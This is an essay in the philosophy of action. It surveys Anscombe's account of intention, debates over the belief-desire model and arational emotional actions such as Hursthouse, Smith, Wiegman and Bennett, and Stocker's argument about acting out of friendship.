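The man can say that he is moving his arm to pump, that he is pumping to replenish the supply, and so on down the list. One can also go back up by asking "How?". He is poisoning them by replenishing the supply, and he is doing that by pumping. In §26 Anscombe says that each description gives the intention with which he acts under the description before it, and that the last gives his intention under all the others. Narboux quotes her remark that this final intention "so to speak swallows up" the earlier ones.

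The man performs one action, and its four descriptions form an ordered series. Other true descriptions of the action are not part of the series. He also makes the pump click and casts a shadow on the rockery, but he is not pumping in order to do either.

The man hopes that good people will then take power and that everyone will live well. This is one of his ends, but it would be odd for him to say, while pumping, "I am making everyone live well". Anscombe thinks that the less we can take success for granted, the more we use "in order to" to describe an end. A woman may travel to London in order to make her uncle change his will, but she would not say on the train that she was making him change it. Millgram explains this difference by what the agent understands. The man knows how pumping gets poison into the house, but has no similar understanding of how killing the people in government would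 lead to a good life for all.

The man's own word does not settle what he intends, either. In §25 Anscombe supposes that he knows about the poison but says he didn't care and was only doing his job. If this is true, he poisons the household knowingly but not intentionally. He can't make it true by telling himself so while he pumps. If he took the job only because the water was poisoned, for instance, we would have good grounds for rejecting his story.

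The stroller's series is short. She is moving her legs, she is walking, and she is out for a stroll. If someone then asks why she is strolling, she may have no further end to give.

### Reasons that lie in the past

In §§12–14, Anscombe denies that giving a reason always means mentioning something further that one is doing or hoping for, though the series at the pump might suggest this. She argues that people can also explain what they did by giving a motive, and that there are three kinds of motive.

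A forward-looking motive is an intention, such as to get the inheritance. An interpretative motive, which Anscombe also calls a motive-in-general, presents the action in a certain light, as in "he did it out of friendship" or "she said it out of love of truth". A backward-looking motive, such as revenge, gratitude or remorse, refers to something that has already happened or, in the case of pity, to how things are now.

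A man who kills his brother's murderer may say that he did it to get revenge. But the killing is itself the revenge, whereas an inheritance would be a further thing he got by killing. Asked why he did it, he can give the complete answer "Because he killed my brother". Gratitude works the same way. A woman takes soup to a neighbour who nursed her through the winter. The act has an end-state, in which the neighbour has soup, but her reason is what the neighbour did for her. Campbell concludes that not all reasons for action cite an aim.

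In §14, Anscombe distinguishes a past event that gives someone a reason to act from a mere cause, such as a noise that makes a person jump. The avenger must think of the past event as bad and of his own action as doing harm, while the grateful woman must think of both as good. If she learns that someone else nursed her, she loses her reason for taking the soup to this neighbour. If a man jumps because he thinks he sees a face at the window, the thought made him jump even if there was no face, and he doesn't need to think of the face as having done him good or harm.

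The daughter who plants a pear tree because she promised her father also gives a reason from the past. Her promise isn't obviously something good or bad that happened to her and that she is now repaying. But in the §16 summary, which Holton quotes in *Anscombe II*, Anscombe allows a past event to be a reason if further questions connect it with an interpretative motive. The daughter could say that she was keeping faith with her father. She would be saying what planting the tree amounted to, without having to add anything she hoped would come of it.

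### What a feeling or a desire merely produces

Anscombe calls the thought of the face at the window a mental cause, meaning something the person saw, heard, felt or thought that led up to what he did (§§9–11). If the man jumps and knocks a cup off the table, he knows without investigation what made him do it, but it was not his reason for doing it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of someone who gasps at a snake's hiss. The mental cause of a feeling differs from the feeling's object. In §10 a child sees some red stuff on the stairs, and his nurse tells him that it is a bit of satin. He hears "Satan" and is terrified. He fears the red stuff, but her remark caused his fear.

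A felt desire can also be a mental cause, as when a sudden desire for an apple sends someone to the cupboard. But people often act in order to get something without any such feeling. In §11 Anscombe describes hearing a knock and going downstairs to open the door without feeling a desire to do so. In another of her cases, someone tears up a message out of spite, so that the man it was meant for will miss an appointment. The person "wanted to make him miss it", but need not have felt a desire for that result first. Perhaps they just read the message, thought "That unspeakable man!", tore it up and laughed.

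For Anscombe, an action that desire produces can also be intentional. She distinguishes things to which the question "Why?" applies from things to which it doesn't, and she separately distinguishes giving a reason from saying what led up to an act. These two distinctions don't coincide. In §5, someone marches up and down because the music of a military band excites him. The excitement is a mental cause and not his reason for marching, yet Anscombe calls the marching voluntary and intentional. Narboux thinks most readers have missed that an intentional action must leave room for mental causes, because this seems to contradict the book's claim that reasons for acting are absolutely distinct from mental causes.

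Yet Anscombe allows that the difference between a reason and a mental cause is not always sharp. If I put something down because you told me to, I could be responding almost automatically or weighing your authority (§15). The first is more like a cause and the second more like a reason, and in many cases there is no point in insisting on either word. The man who kicks the door is similarly hard to classify. The letter may have insulted him, which would suggest a backward-looking motive such as revenge, but kicking the door does not harm the person who wrote it.

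Anscombe uses "want" in yet another sense when she discusses practical reasoning. In §36 she sets aside idle wishes, hopes and felt desires, and says that the primitive sign of the wanting she has in mind is trying to get something. A dog that smells meat behind a door and scratches at it wants the meat in this sense. The woman on her way to London likewise wants what she is going there for, even if she feels nothing in particular about her uncle's will. A man who says he wants to learn Italian but does nothing about it only wishes he knew it. In this sense, anyone who acts with an end in view wants that end, whether or not a feeling drives them, so "she did it because she wanted to" doesn't pick out a special class of actions driven by desire.

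Anscombe also denies that a reason is a cause of the action, and here she disagrees with Davidson. Singh describes her alternative as a kind of explanation that interprets the action from the agent's point of view and cannot be reduced to ordinary causal explanation.

### The saucer of mud

We can always ask a person what she wants something for. In §37 Anscombe imagines someone who says "I want a saucer of mud" and, when asked what for, replies that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. We would not yet understand him, so we would ask what is desirable about the mud. He might answer that it is a symbol of something, that there is something delightful about it, or that he just wants something to call his own. Any of these answers would be a desirability characterisation, a description that shows what he sees as good in having the mud.

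Once we have a description like that, it no longer makes sense to ask "What for?". Millgram gives the example of a man in a queue at a fair. He is queuing to get tickets, and he is getting tickets to ride the roller coaster, which he wants to do because it's fun. Having fun is not a further end that he achieves by means of riding, and someone who asked what the fun was for would not have understood. But one can still ask what is fun about it and get an informative answer.

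A desirability characterisation doesn't have to mention pleasure. In §38 Anscombe describes a Nazi in his last hour who says that it befits a Nazi to spend it killing Jews. The answer is monstrous, and we can attack the reasoning in other ways, but there is no further "What for?" to ask, because he sees the killing as fitting. Neither "fun" nor "fitting" names a result, so a chain of reasons can end with what is good about doing the thing itself, as the stroller's may end with "It's lovely out".

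If anyone who wants something must be able to say what is good about it, it is unclear how the author in the garden can act for no particular reason. According to Millgram, Anscombe excludes such cases from her demand in §38, but in §51 she suggests that even someone who "just wants to" do something can be asked what would be pleasant or interesting about it. The two passages may be consistent. In §41 Anscombe says that in practical reasoning the thing wanted is at a distance from the particular action. The man who wants mud has to go and get it, so we ask what makes it worth getting. The author who says she just thought she would take a turn round the garden isn't reporting anything she went there to get. But §51 concerns an intention for the future. If she tells us in June that she is going to walk round the garden at noon on the first of August, "I just want to" is a much stranger answer.

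### Must an agent see some good in what she does?

Bond (1981), in *On Desiring the Desirable*, quotes the general claim that Anscombe draws from the example of the saucer of mud, that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". He can be wrong that the thing is good, but what he sees in it must really be one of the many forms of good. A man can want a drink that will do him nothing but harm, because pleasure is one of those forms. He can't explain wanting the mud by saying that there is exactly a saucerful of it, since there is nothing good about being a saucerful.

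In §39 Anscombe tests this on Satan, who says in John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, "Evil be thou my good". She thinks that if we ask him what is good about evil, he can answer that it keeps his will free and unsubmissive. Liberty is a form of good, so he too sees some good in what he wants. David Velleman complained that this makes for "a rather sappy Satan", who still loves the good at heart.

More ordinary cases also support Velleman. In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), Michael Stocker argued that moods such as despair can leave people unmoved by what they believe to be good, and that people can want to do harm. A woman might tear up old letters in a rage at herself and say that she did it because they were precious. A defender of Anscombe can find a good here, perhaps relief or a punishment she thinks she deserves. But if the defender supplies relief whenever the agent can't name a good, Anscombe's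 claim rules out very little. The claim is more plausible as one about what others need in order to understand a person who is *after* something, which is how Anscombe introduces it with the saucer of mud. We can understand the woman with the letters without assuming she believed that tearing them up was good in some way.

Frey (2023) defends a stronger claim, that to know what one is doing intentionally just is to know the supposed good of doing it, because acting intentionally is consciously putting a rational order into effect. This fits the man at the pump, who knows both that he is poisoning tyrants and what he takes to be the good of pumping. Someone who is doodling for no particular reason is a harder case. She knows that she is doodling, but if she also knows some good of it, it is odd that she can't say what it is. Frey could reply that doodling is a borderline case of intentional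 action, which is how Anscombe herself treats the merely voluntary.

### Means to an end, or part of a whole

Even if Anscombe is right that a chain of reasons can end in something good about the activity, philosophers dispute how its links are related. The usual reading is that they run from means to end. Narboux says that any two descriptions in the series at the pump are related as doing one thing in order to do another, and that the agent has this order in mind by working out means to an end. Candace Vogler develops Anscombe's position in *Reasonably Vicious* (2002), which Millgram describes as concentrating on sequences of actions in which the last is the end.

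This suits a trip to the dentist but fits the stroll badly, because the earlier steps of a stroll are not taken for the sake of the last one. The woman doesn't take a step at ten past six in order to take her last step at half past.

Michael Thompson's *Life and Action* (2008) instead explains an action by the larger action it is part of. A man breaking eggs can say "I'm making an omelette", and breaking the eggs is a phase of making it. In the same way, the woman takes this step because she is out for a walk, and the step is part of the walk. Nothing that comes after the walk has to explain it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Essays on Anscombe's Intention* reports that for Thompson, to intend an action is already to be in the process of doing it, though he doesn't argue in that book that this was Anscombe's own view. If he is right, an intention to walk can't be an earlier event that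 sets the whole walk going.

Thompson's account also fits what the study of telicity showed about walking. One step is not yet a walk, so when the woman explains a step by saying "because I'm walking," she does more than report that she took it. And since a stroll has no built-in endpoint, the step can be part of one even if she is called back indoors a moment later.

A defender of means and ends can answer that being a part doesn't explain enough. While he makes the omelette, the man also drips egg on the floor. This may well be part of what happens in the making, but making an omelette isn't his reason for dripping egg. Breaking the eggs is different because he takes it to contribute to there being an omelette, and that sounds like a means again. This seems right for omelettes. In the stroll, though, each step contributes only to the strolling, so if we call the step a means, we have to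 allow means to an end that is already under way and is not a result.

According to Millgram, Thompson also holds that every action has further actions as its parts, without limit. That is harder to accept, because the woman's step may be intentional, but it is doubtful whether the first quarter of it is. In §30 Anscombe remarks that people with a skill don't consider the details of their movements at all.

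Millgram thinks Anscombe described how one action becomes another when we place it in a wider setting, and that sequences and parts are both special cases of this. On his reading, the wider action need not take longer or contain anything else. He quotes one of her later examples, in which someone puts ink on paper and in doing so signs her name, joins a petition and keeps a promise. In that setting, signing her name is all there is to joining the petition, rather than one part of it.

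The example of the daughter's tree supports this reading well. She buys the tree in order to plant it, and digging the hole is part of planting it. But planting the tree is neither a step toward keeping her promise nor a part of keeping it, because once the tree is in the ground she has nothing else to do. We could still say that she plants it "in order to keep her promise", just as the avenger can say that he kills in order to be revenged, so the words "in order to" don't by themselves show that an agent has a further end.

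## Can a desire and a belief explain an act that is not a means?

A defender of the belief-desire model can say that the woman strolls because she wants to stroll and believes that what she is doing is strolling. This satisfies Davidson's formula. But one can give the same kind of explanation for any intentional act, which is why many philosophers distrust it.

### "She just wanted to"

Such a desire and belief can help explain what someone does. Suppose a beginner at a dance wants to waltz and believes that he is waltzing. When his partner tells him that he is doing a foxtrot, he changes his steps. He isn't waltzing as a means to anything, yet we need both his desire and his mistaken belief to explain what he did before and after she spoke. The woman's desire for a stroll may also explain why she turned down a lift, got out her boots and was cross when it began to rain. We can learn even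 from the remark "she just wanted to" that she wasn't going to the shop and that her doctor hadn't sent her.

We learn much less when the act is our only evidence for the desire. Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) distinguishes unmotivated from motivated desires. Unmotivated desires, such as hunger, simply come over us. We arrive at motivated desires because something else moves us, as when a hungry man finds nothing to eat in the house and wants to go shopping. Like Anscombe, Nagel accepted that anyone who intentionally pursues something can be said to want it. But sometimes this is true only because she is pursuing it, whatever moved her to do so. If the thought of her old age moves a woman to save money, it follows that she wants to provide for her old age, but that desire need not have helped to move her.

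If the daughter plants the pear tree because she promised to, it follows in the same way that she wanted to plant it. A follower of Davidson may ask why the promise moved her when it might not have moved her brother, and may answer that she wants to keep her promises. That desire does explain something, because it also leads us to expect that she returns the books she borrows. She combines it with a belief that planting the tree will keep a promise. It differs from the desire to plant the tree, which we could have inferred from the planting alone.

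The charge of emptiness is therefore that "he wanted to do it" often tells us only that he did it intentionally, which we already knew when we asked why he did it. Bennett (2016) points out in *Expressive Actions* that someone who asks why a man jumped in the air will not be satisfied to hear that he wanted to jump and believed that moving his legs in this way was jumping. She will ask why he wanted to jump. Critics bring a parallel charge against utility theory.

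### Hursthouse's arational actions

The stroller can at least say what is nice about strolling. Rosalind Hursthouse argued in *Arational Actions* (1991) that people do some things intentionally without seeing anything good in them. Her examples include rumpling someone's hair out of love, jumping up and down for joy, covering one's face in the dark out of shame, kicking a door in anger, and a widower rolling about in his dead wife's clothes out of grief. In the most discussed case, Jane tears at a photograph of Joan, whom she hates, and gouges out the eyes.

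Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, set out three conditions that Hursthouse thought most acts of these types meet:

1. The agent acts intentionally.
2. She doesn't act for a reason, meaning a desire together with a belief that the act will serve it.
3. She would not have done it if she had not been in the grip of an emotion.

The third condition separates these acts from doodling or wandering down the garden for no particular reason, which a calm person can do. Hursthouse called the acts arational because she did not think they were, as a class, contrary to reason. She also allowed that the standard model applies in some cases, such as when a father rumples his child's hair believing that this will show the child he loves her.

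Beliefs do play some part in the other cases. Jane would leave the photograph alone if she thought it was of somebody else. But the model needs a belief that connects the act with what Jane wants. If she wants to scratch out Joan's eyes, the belief that would make sense of attacking the photograph is that this will somehow injure Joan, and Jane doesn't believe that.

Hursthouse also considered two more ordinary pairs of desire and belief. The agent might want to express an emotion and believe that the act would express it, or she might want pleasure and expect the act to give her some. Either can sometimes be true. But a man who jumps when his team scores need not be trying to show his joy or add to it. Hursthouse concluded that the best explanation of such a jump is that he was overjoyed. She accepted the standard model for other emotional acts, such as running from a bull, where the agent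 wants to stay alive and believes that running will help.

### Smith's desire and Goldie's wish

Michael Smith replied in 1998 that Hursthouse had overlooked the most obvious desire and belief. The widower wants to roll about in his wife's clothes and believes he can do so by doing just what he is doing. This is the quick answer again, and Smith admitted that on its own it was "distinctly unsatisfying", so he also appealed to the widower's grief. In his view, someone in the grip of grief is by definition disposed to think, want and do all sorts of things, such as crying, dwelling on memories and holding close whatever recalls the dead person. The grief explains the desire, which together with the belief explains the act.

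Adam Kovach and Craig De Lancey objected that the desire now adds nothing to the explanation. If grief disposes a man to *do* such things, the grief alone explains the rolling about. Smith answers that grief also makes the man's voice drop, which he doesn't do intentionally, and that the desire and the belief make the rolling about an action and not something that merely happens to him. This gives them only a narrow role, because a neighbour who finds the man on the floor among the dresses can already see that he is doing it intentionally, and wants to know why.

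Peter Goldie (2000) thought that Smith's added desire itself needed explaining. We understand at once why Jane, who hates Joan, would want to scratch out Joan's eyes, and Goldie called such desires "primitively intelligible". We don't understand in the same way why she would want to scratch a picture of Joan. Goldie proposed that Jane wishes to scratch out Joan's eyes, meaning that she desires to do it and also imagines doing it. On his account, civilised restraint keeps her from attacking Joan, so she scratches the picture instead.

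Goldie's proposal explains why Jane goes for the eyes and not for a corner of the picture. But she could imagine the attack without carrying it out. Scarantino and Nielsen argue that to explain why she acts, Goldie has to bring back a desire to scratch the picture, the same desire he found puzzling in Smith's account. The wish also doesn't explain why the man kicks the door, unless the door stands for somebody. Goldie conceded that when it doesn't, Hursthouse is probably right and the man kicks simply because he is in the grip of anger.

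Jane may not even want to hurt Joan. Bennett thinks it is enough that gouging out the eyes captures how she feels about Joan. Müller and Wong, in *Which emotional behaviors are actions?*, reply that Jane finds it satisfying, and that an aggressive desire aimed at Joan herself best explains the satisfaction. They may be right about Jane, but people also get satisfaction from slamming a door with nobody in mind.

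### Can a feeling move someone by itself?

Sabine Döring (2003) tried to explain such acts without the added desire. Philosophers often say that beliefs and desires have opposite *directions of fit*. A belief that doesn't match the world should change, whereas someone with an unsatisfied desire is disposed to change the world. Döring pointed out that an emotion need not call for any change in the world. Grief for a mother presents her death as a loss, and nothing the mourner does could put that right. The grief may therefore give the mourner no end to pursue, though it still moves her to act. Döring held that it does so through its affect, the way it feels. When an emotion does supply an end, as fear supplies the end of avoiding danger, people act with a purpose in the ordinary way.

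Scarantino and Nielsen object that many feelings don't move anyone to do anything. A person can feel the air from a ceiling fan in her hair and just sit there. Döring can reply that this isn't an emotional feeling, but unless she explains how emotional feelings move people to act, she has only replaced Hursthouse's unexplained emotion with an unexplained feeling.

Wiegman (2020), in *Emotional Actions Without Goals*, also raises the worry that the agent may be acting to keep the feeling going if it is pleasant, in which case the belief-desire model applies. This is a fair point about joy but is less convincing about grief, which the widower is hardly trying to prolong.

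### The same desire without the emotion

Scarantino and Nielsen argue that desires and beliefs are neither sufficient nor necessary to cause emotional actions. To show that they are not sufficient, they imagine a man who feels no grief but rolls about in his dead wife's clothes because he has a fetish for them. Like the grieving widower, he wants to roll about in the clothes and believes that he is doing so. Since both men have this desire and belief, these cannot be what makes the grieving widower's act an act of grief.

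One argument that desires and beliefs are not necessary uses De Lancey's example of a father who shoots a vicious dog that has attacked his daughter, and keeps shooting long after the dog is clearly dead. If he were shooting because he wanted to kill the dog, we would expect him to stop. A related argument concerns a man whose roof may collapse under snow. If he simply wanted his family to be safe and believed that the roof might fall, he would collect what they needed and lead them out by the best exit. But a terrified man forgets the children's coats, trips over things and shouts contradictory orders.

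The example of the fetishist shows less than it seems to. Suppose a man with a limp walks to the barber's. His desire for a haircut explains why he walks there, though not why he limps. Smith can likewise say that the same kind of desire explains why both men are rolling about, and that grief explains the trembling and the urgency.

The case of the father with the gun is harder for Smith to explain. Smith could say that once the dog was dead, the father had a new desire to go on shooting. But our only evidence for this desire is that he went on shooting, so it seems to be the kind of desire that, as Nagel noticed, we can ascribe to anyone who acts. Scarantino and Nielsen make a similar complaint about philosophers who attribute to emotional people special desires that are as urgent or as blind as needed to explain their behaviour.

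Their own theory still includes goals. They hold that an emotion is a tendency to act, with its own goal, that takes priority over whatever else the person is doing. The goal of anger is to remove an obstacle that the angry person blames for something, and the goal of love is to be close to someone, which is why people rumple each other's hair. When the goal is out of reach, the person may do something else, which students of animal behaviour call displacement. A male stickleback that meets a rival at the border of their territories is inclined both to attack and to flee, but starts digging instead. A lioness whose cub has bitten her may attack a tree trunk. On this theory, Jane displaces her hatred onto a symbol of Joan, and the man who is furious about a letter kicks the door because the person who wrote the letter isn't there.

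Müller and Wong accept much of this, but point out that people also ruffle the hair of someone they are already holding in their arms, when there is no more closeness to gain. They also doubt that people normally jump for joy to communicate, which is the purpose Scarantino and Nielsen propose. Jumping may have helped our ancestors by drawing others in. If so, that helps explain why people jump for joy, but it doesn't follow that the man whose team has scored is jumping as a means to anything.

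### Emotions without goals

Wiegman thinks that this debate has gone on for so long because nobody said clearly enough what a goal is. If even a thermostat has a goal, it is easy to find one for the man at the door. He therefore takes Smith's remarks about desire and works them up into a stricter account, on which a goal is a single representation that does two jobs:

- It selects what the agent does. She does something because she has information that it will bring her closer to the goal.
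- It fixes what would satisfy her. Other things being equal, she stops once she registers that she has reached the goal.

Someone who wants a cold beer walks to the refrigerator if he thinks there is one in it, and does something different if he knows there isn't. In both cases he stops looking when he has his beer. A simple clothes dryer runs for a set time whether or not the clothes are dry. A thermostat responds to the temperature and switches the heating off when the room is warm enough. But it has no information that heating warms a room, because its makers built that assumption into it. If an electrician wired it to a cooler by mistake, it would go on cooling a cold room.

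Wiegman suggests that some emotions are like the thermostat. In his model of anger, one mechanism monitors whether other people care about one's interests as much as one expects them to. If they don't, it triggers a general tendency to move against someone or something. The person's ordinary planning and movement abilities then determine how to do so, whether by shouting, hitting or spreading rumours. But the tendency may carry no information about who caused the anger, or about whether moving against this particular person would put things right. In that case, no single representation both selects the behaviour and specifies what would end the anger.

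He doesn't claim that all anger is like this. People can also predict what an angry act will achieve, compare the prediction with what happens and adjust what they do next. When they choose an act because of such a prediction, they have a goal in the full sense.

Wiegman's literary example is Farrington, from a story in James Joyce's *Dubliners*. Farrington has had a humiliating day, has pawned his watch and has twice lost a trial of strength to a much younger man. He comes home, finds the kitchen fire nearly out and beats his small son with a stick.

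Wiegman also draws on experiments about triggered displaced aggression. In a typical one he describes, from Pedersen and colleagues (2000), the experimenters provoked half of the participants by having them solve difficult anagrams and read out their answers over jarring music, while a frustrated voice kept telling them to speak louder. The other half had easy anagrams, soft music and neutral interruptions. The participants then dealt with an assistant. For half of them, the assistant misread some of the prompts and politely told them that they had scored below average. For the rest, the assistant made no mistakes and reported an average score. All the participants then rated the assistant, believing that their ratings would affect the assistant's chances of a summer internship.

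| | Assistant made mistakes and reported a poor score | Assistant made no mistakes and reported an average score |
|---|---|---|
| Provoked by the experimenter | Negative rating | No negative rating |
| Not provoked | No negative rating | No negative rating |

Only the participants who had been treated rudely by the experimenter and then heard the assistant make mistakes rated the assistant negatively. Wiegman finds it hard to say what they wanted to achieve. If they wanted to punish the assistant for the mistakes, the unprovoked participants who heard the same mistakes should have wanted to do so too. If they wanted to recover their standing after the experimenter's rudeness, the provoked participants should also have given the assistant a negative rating when the assistant made no mistakes. He adds that people often lash out even when they know that a calm reply would do more for their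 standing.

Alternatively, a participant who is still annoyed about the anagrams may sincerely think that the assistant's mistakes were worse than they were, and give a low rating because she thinks it fair. This would explain why a low rating required both the provocation and the mistakes, and it would be an ordinary belief-desire explanation with a biased belief. We can't determine from the ratings alone which account is correct. The father in De Lancey's example suits Wiegman's purpose better because he has no false belief about the dog, but this is an imaginary example rather than a finding.

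If anger has a goal, people should calm down when they achieve it. *A goal model of catharsis* (2012) concedes that social psychologists have repeatedly refuted the idea that aggression reduces later aggression. But it proposes that aggressive thoughts come to mind easily until the person fulfils a goal, so an aggressive act may or may not quieten them, depending on whether it fulfils that goal. The psychologist Agnes Moors goes further, holding that emotional behaviour is just goal-directed behaviour in which the goals matter a great deal. *Moors' Eliminativism Cross-Examined* (2026) argues against her, but psychologists have not settled the dispute in Wiegman's favour.

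The stroll is also a problem for Wiegman's test. The woman is strolling from her first few steps, and she knows it. If strolling were her goal in his sense, we would expect her to stop almost at once. He mentions that some goals, such as staying fit, are never fully realised, but the stroller's end is fully realised all along and she carries on. His second condition therefore fits ends that can be completed, but an act with an atelic end can fail the test. He would need a different condition for atelic ends, perhaps that the agent stops when she has had enough.

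Wiegman leaves open whether the angry person has a reason. He thinks it more plausible that she lacks a goal than that she lacks a reason, since we might say she acted because she was angry or because the act felt appropriate. He holds that she counts as acting because she organises what she does, and that she can do so without a clear grasp of its aim.

### Carrying the coffin

Bennett agrees with Hursthouse that many emotional acts are not means to anything, but denies that people do them for no reason. His main example is his grandfather's funeral. The funeral director asked whether Bennett and his brothers wanted to carry the coffin or leave it to the staff. They decided to carry it, and Bennett later wondered why.

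Bennett and his brothers had several possible reasons for carrying their grandfather's coffin. It was customary, Bennett thought their mother would have wished it, and they might also have wanted to show others what their grandfather had meant to them. Bennett accepts that some of these were good reasons, but he thinks they leave out the most important one, which was that carrying the coffin seemed a fitting way to honour his grandfather. It was almost the last thing anyone could do for him, and it had to be done gently and steadily. The staff would have got the coffin to the same place, but the brothers wanted to carry him themselves.

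On Bennett's view, an expressive act gives outward form to the agent's sense of how much a situation matters. It is more like a belief than a desire, because the agent is trying to match how things are, not to change them. She can succeed or fail at this. A man who left the coffin to the staff might feel afterwards that he had not paid his respects properly, even if nobody thought worse of him. So the agent has a reason to choose one act over another, though she wants nothing further to come of it.

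Bennett argues that people can respond to reasons from habit and on the spur of the moment, so jumping for joy can be a response to reasons even though nobody deliberates first. We ruffle the hair of children, whom we look at affectionately from above, but it would be rude to do it to an adult stranger. Joyful people jump up and dejected people slump, and he thinks "up" suits a sense that everything is possible. He doesn't extend this account to all emotions. Someone who runs away in fear isn't doing justice to the danger, and he thinks a spiteful person is usually trying to bring somebody down.

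Müller and Wong accept Bennett's account of the coffin but think he misdescribes the jump. A man doesn't jump *in order to* give form to his joy, since jumping is already giving form to it. They prefer a suggestion by Bennett Helm, who distinguishes the point of an act from an end to which it is a means. The point of jumping for joy is to celebrate, and the jumping is the celebration, much as planting the tree is how the daughter's promise is kept and not a step towards keeping it. Müller and Wong also doubt that kicking a door symbolises anything.

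In *The Problem of Expressive Action* (2021), Bennett considers the objection that if joy is enough to explain the jump, a reason is redundant. He replies that many people who act out of emotion are guided by their idea of what he calls expressive reasons. This reply is convincing when the agent cares about getting the act right, as the brothers did, but less so when the agent would have been just as happy to shout as to jump.

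### Reasons that people barely notice

Some philosophers argue that most of Hursthouse's agents act for more ordinary reasons. They first claim that someone can act for a reason she is hardly aware of. A chemistry student who leaves her course out of boredom, while believing that she ought to finish it, may be responding to the fact that she would be miserable if she stayed, which is a good reason to leave. These philosophers add that it is often good for people to express their feelings and that bottling them up seems to be unhealthy. A woman who leaps for the leaves on a branch, or who lets herself cry, may have an inkling of this. If the inkling helps to explain what she does, she acts for a reason.

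Much depends on whether the inkling helps to explain the crying. A good cry may do her good without that being one of her reasons, just as fresh air is among the stroller's reasons only if she goes out partly to get some. If the inkling does help to explain the crying, she is crying at least partly in order to feel better, so the crying is a means. Hursthouse already allowed that some acts of these types are means, though the argument may show that there are more of them than she thought. The argument doesn't help much with Jane, whom its defenders regard as an unusual and partly irrational case.

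### Which version survives?

If the belief-desire model requires that people always act on a belief that the act is a *means* to something, it is false of a stroll taken for its own sake or a jump for joy. A defender can weaken the model to require only that the agent wanted to do what she did and believed she was doing it. That version is true of nearly every intentional act, but it is of no use to a psychologist unless there is evidence of the desire besides the act itself.

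Davidson's own version does better, provided we add Anscombe's demand to know what is desirable about the thing wanted. The brothers favoured acts that would honour their grandfather, and they believed that carrying his coffin was one. This explanation has content because it implies that they would have gone back for the right coffin if they had learned they were carrying the wrong one. The stroller's desire for a pleasant half-hour outdoors explains her walk in the same way, since she would probably stay at home if it were pouring.

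The man at the door may not fit this version. He does if he kicked the door to let off steam, or if he was pretending it was the person who wrote the letter. But he may have seen nothing good in kicking doors, then or later. If so, he wanted to kick it only in the sense that anyone who acts intentionally wants to do what they do, and his anger explains the kick better than any desire we could add.

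## Can one act for a friend or from duty without aiming at a result?

When Bennett and his brothers carried the coffin, they did it for their grandfather, though they could no longer improve anything for him. Similarly, a man might take the bus across town to sit with a sick friend. If he hopes to cheer her up, a goal-directed model can treat her better mood as his goal. But he goes for *her* sake, and she is not a state of affairs that he could bring about.

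### "In order to" and "for the sake of"

Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, separates two phrases that philosophers often treat as equivalent. "In order to" introduces something to do or achieve, as when someone goes to the park in order to feed the ducks. "For the sake of" can also introduce a person or a value, such as equality. We can turn any "in order to" into a clumsy "for the sake of", since a man who goes to the fridge in order to get milk also goes for the sake of getting milk. The reverse isn't always possible. A person can want happiness for its own sake, but nobody is happy in order to be happy. Similarly, the visitor goes for his friend's sake, but to say what he goes "in order to" do, we have to add a verb, and he may not have had any particular action in mind.

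Aristotle may have noticed something similar. According to Gelber, he refers five times to two ways of being "that for the sake of which", and almost all commentators take these to be an aim and a beneficiary. A doctor's aim, for example, is health, and the beneficiary is the patient. Gelber thinks Aristotle was instead contrasting a thing's objective with the user of an instrument, in the sense that a saw is for the carpenter. If she is right, he wasn't describing anything much like the visitor and his friend.

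To say that someone acts for another person's sake is to describe his attitude to her, whether or not she gains anything. "Beneficiary" therefore isn't quite the right word for the friend. A garage owner who gives his customers honest advice only to keep their business benefits them, but he does it for his own sake. The daughter planted the pear tree for her father's sake, although he was dead and perhaps beyond benefit.

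### Stocker's argument

In 1976 Michael Stocker imagined a bored and lonely hospital patient who thanks a visitor, Smith, for coming. Smith says he came because it was his duty. The patient takes this for modesty, then realises it is literally true, and the visit seems to lack something. In *Values and Purposes* (1981), Stocker argued that no purpose could supply what is missing.

*The problem of loneliness and the place of teleological action in friendship* (Hildebrand, 2025) explains that Stocker distinguishes an act's source from its end, and holds that an act is friendly because of its source. If we tried to define friendly acts by their end instead, an obvious candidate would be friendship itself. Stocker describes three people who have this end. One courts somebody in order to become friends. Another does something because the friendship will suffer otherwise. A third doesn't want to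 do what his friend asks and isn't moved by liking him, but does it because friendship requires it. Nothing in these descriptions suggests that any of the three acts out of concern for the other person.

Stocker then generalises, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. One can reconstruct his argument as a dilemma:

1. Suppose that acting out of friendship consists in having certain purposes, or dispositions to have them.
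2. If we can describe those purposes without using the phrase "out of friendship", someone could have them all without liking or caring about the "friend".
3. If we can't, we are using friendship to explain the purposes, so the purposes don't explain friendship.
4. Either way, an act is not friendly because of its purpose.

A natural reply is that the visitor's purpose is the friend's good. This improves on Smith's duty because it is at least about her, but it is not enough for friendship. A nephew who needs her in a good mood before she signs her will also wants to cheer her up. We can exclude him by requiring that the visitor want her good for its own sake, but a kind nurse may want that too. Hurka (2006), in *Value and Friendship*, describes two people who have read about each other in a newspaper and now each care more about the other's good than about anyone else's, though they have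 never met and are not friends. Hurka suggests that friends must care about each other partly *because of* a shared history. That seems right, but the history is the source of their concern, so accepting Hurka's condition means adding a source to the purpose, as Stocker said we must.

But the argument doesn't show that friendly acts lack purposes. We could argue the same way about greed. A treasurer may take money for a hospital with exactly the same plan as a greedy man, so the plan alone doesn't make an act greedy. Yet greedy people aim at results, and friends and lovers often do too. Hurka mentions Sydney Carton, who at the end of *A Tale of Two Cities* goes to the guillotine in place of the man Lucie loves. Carton acts out of love and is trying to secure her happiness.

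A visit that can achieve nothing is a better example for Stocker. Suppose the friend is unconscious and will not wake, and the man goes to sit with her anyway. He will probably stay even if he finds a hospital volunteer already at her bedside, because he wanted to sit with her himself, not just to make sure she wasn't alone. Sitting with her is an activity, not a further result. In the broad sense he still has an end, but we can't explain why he has it without mentioning their friendship.

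### When the friendship is a goal

Hildebrand thinks Stocker idealises friendship. If people have a duty to relieve loneliness, some friendships will begin from duty or need, and Hildebrand wants to count them as genuine. Setiya advises lonely people to attend to a potential friend rather than to the potential friendship. Hildebrand points out that this is advice on how to make friends. Someone who has just moved to a new city may follow it with that goal at the back of her mind.

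He also describes a man who is losing touch with an old friend. The man may now feel less for this friend than for a newer one, but he wants their shared history to continue, so he acts to preserve the friendship. This is a good objection to Stocker's second example, because wanting to stay friends with this particular person is already a way of caring about him.

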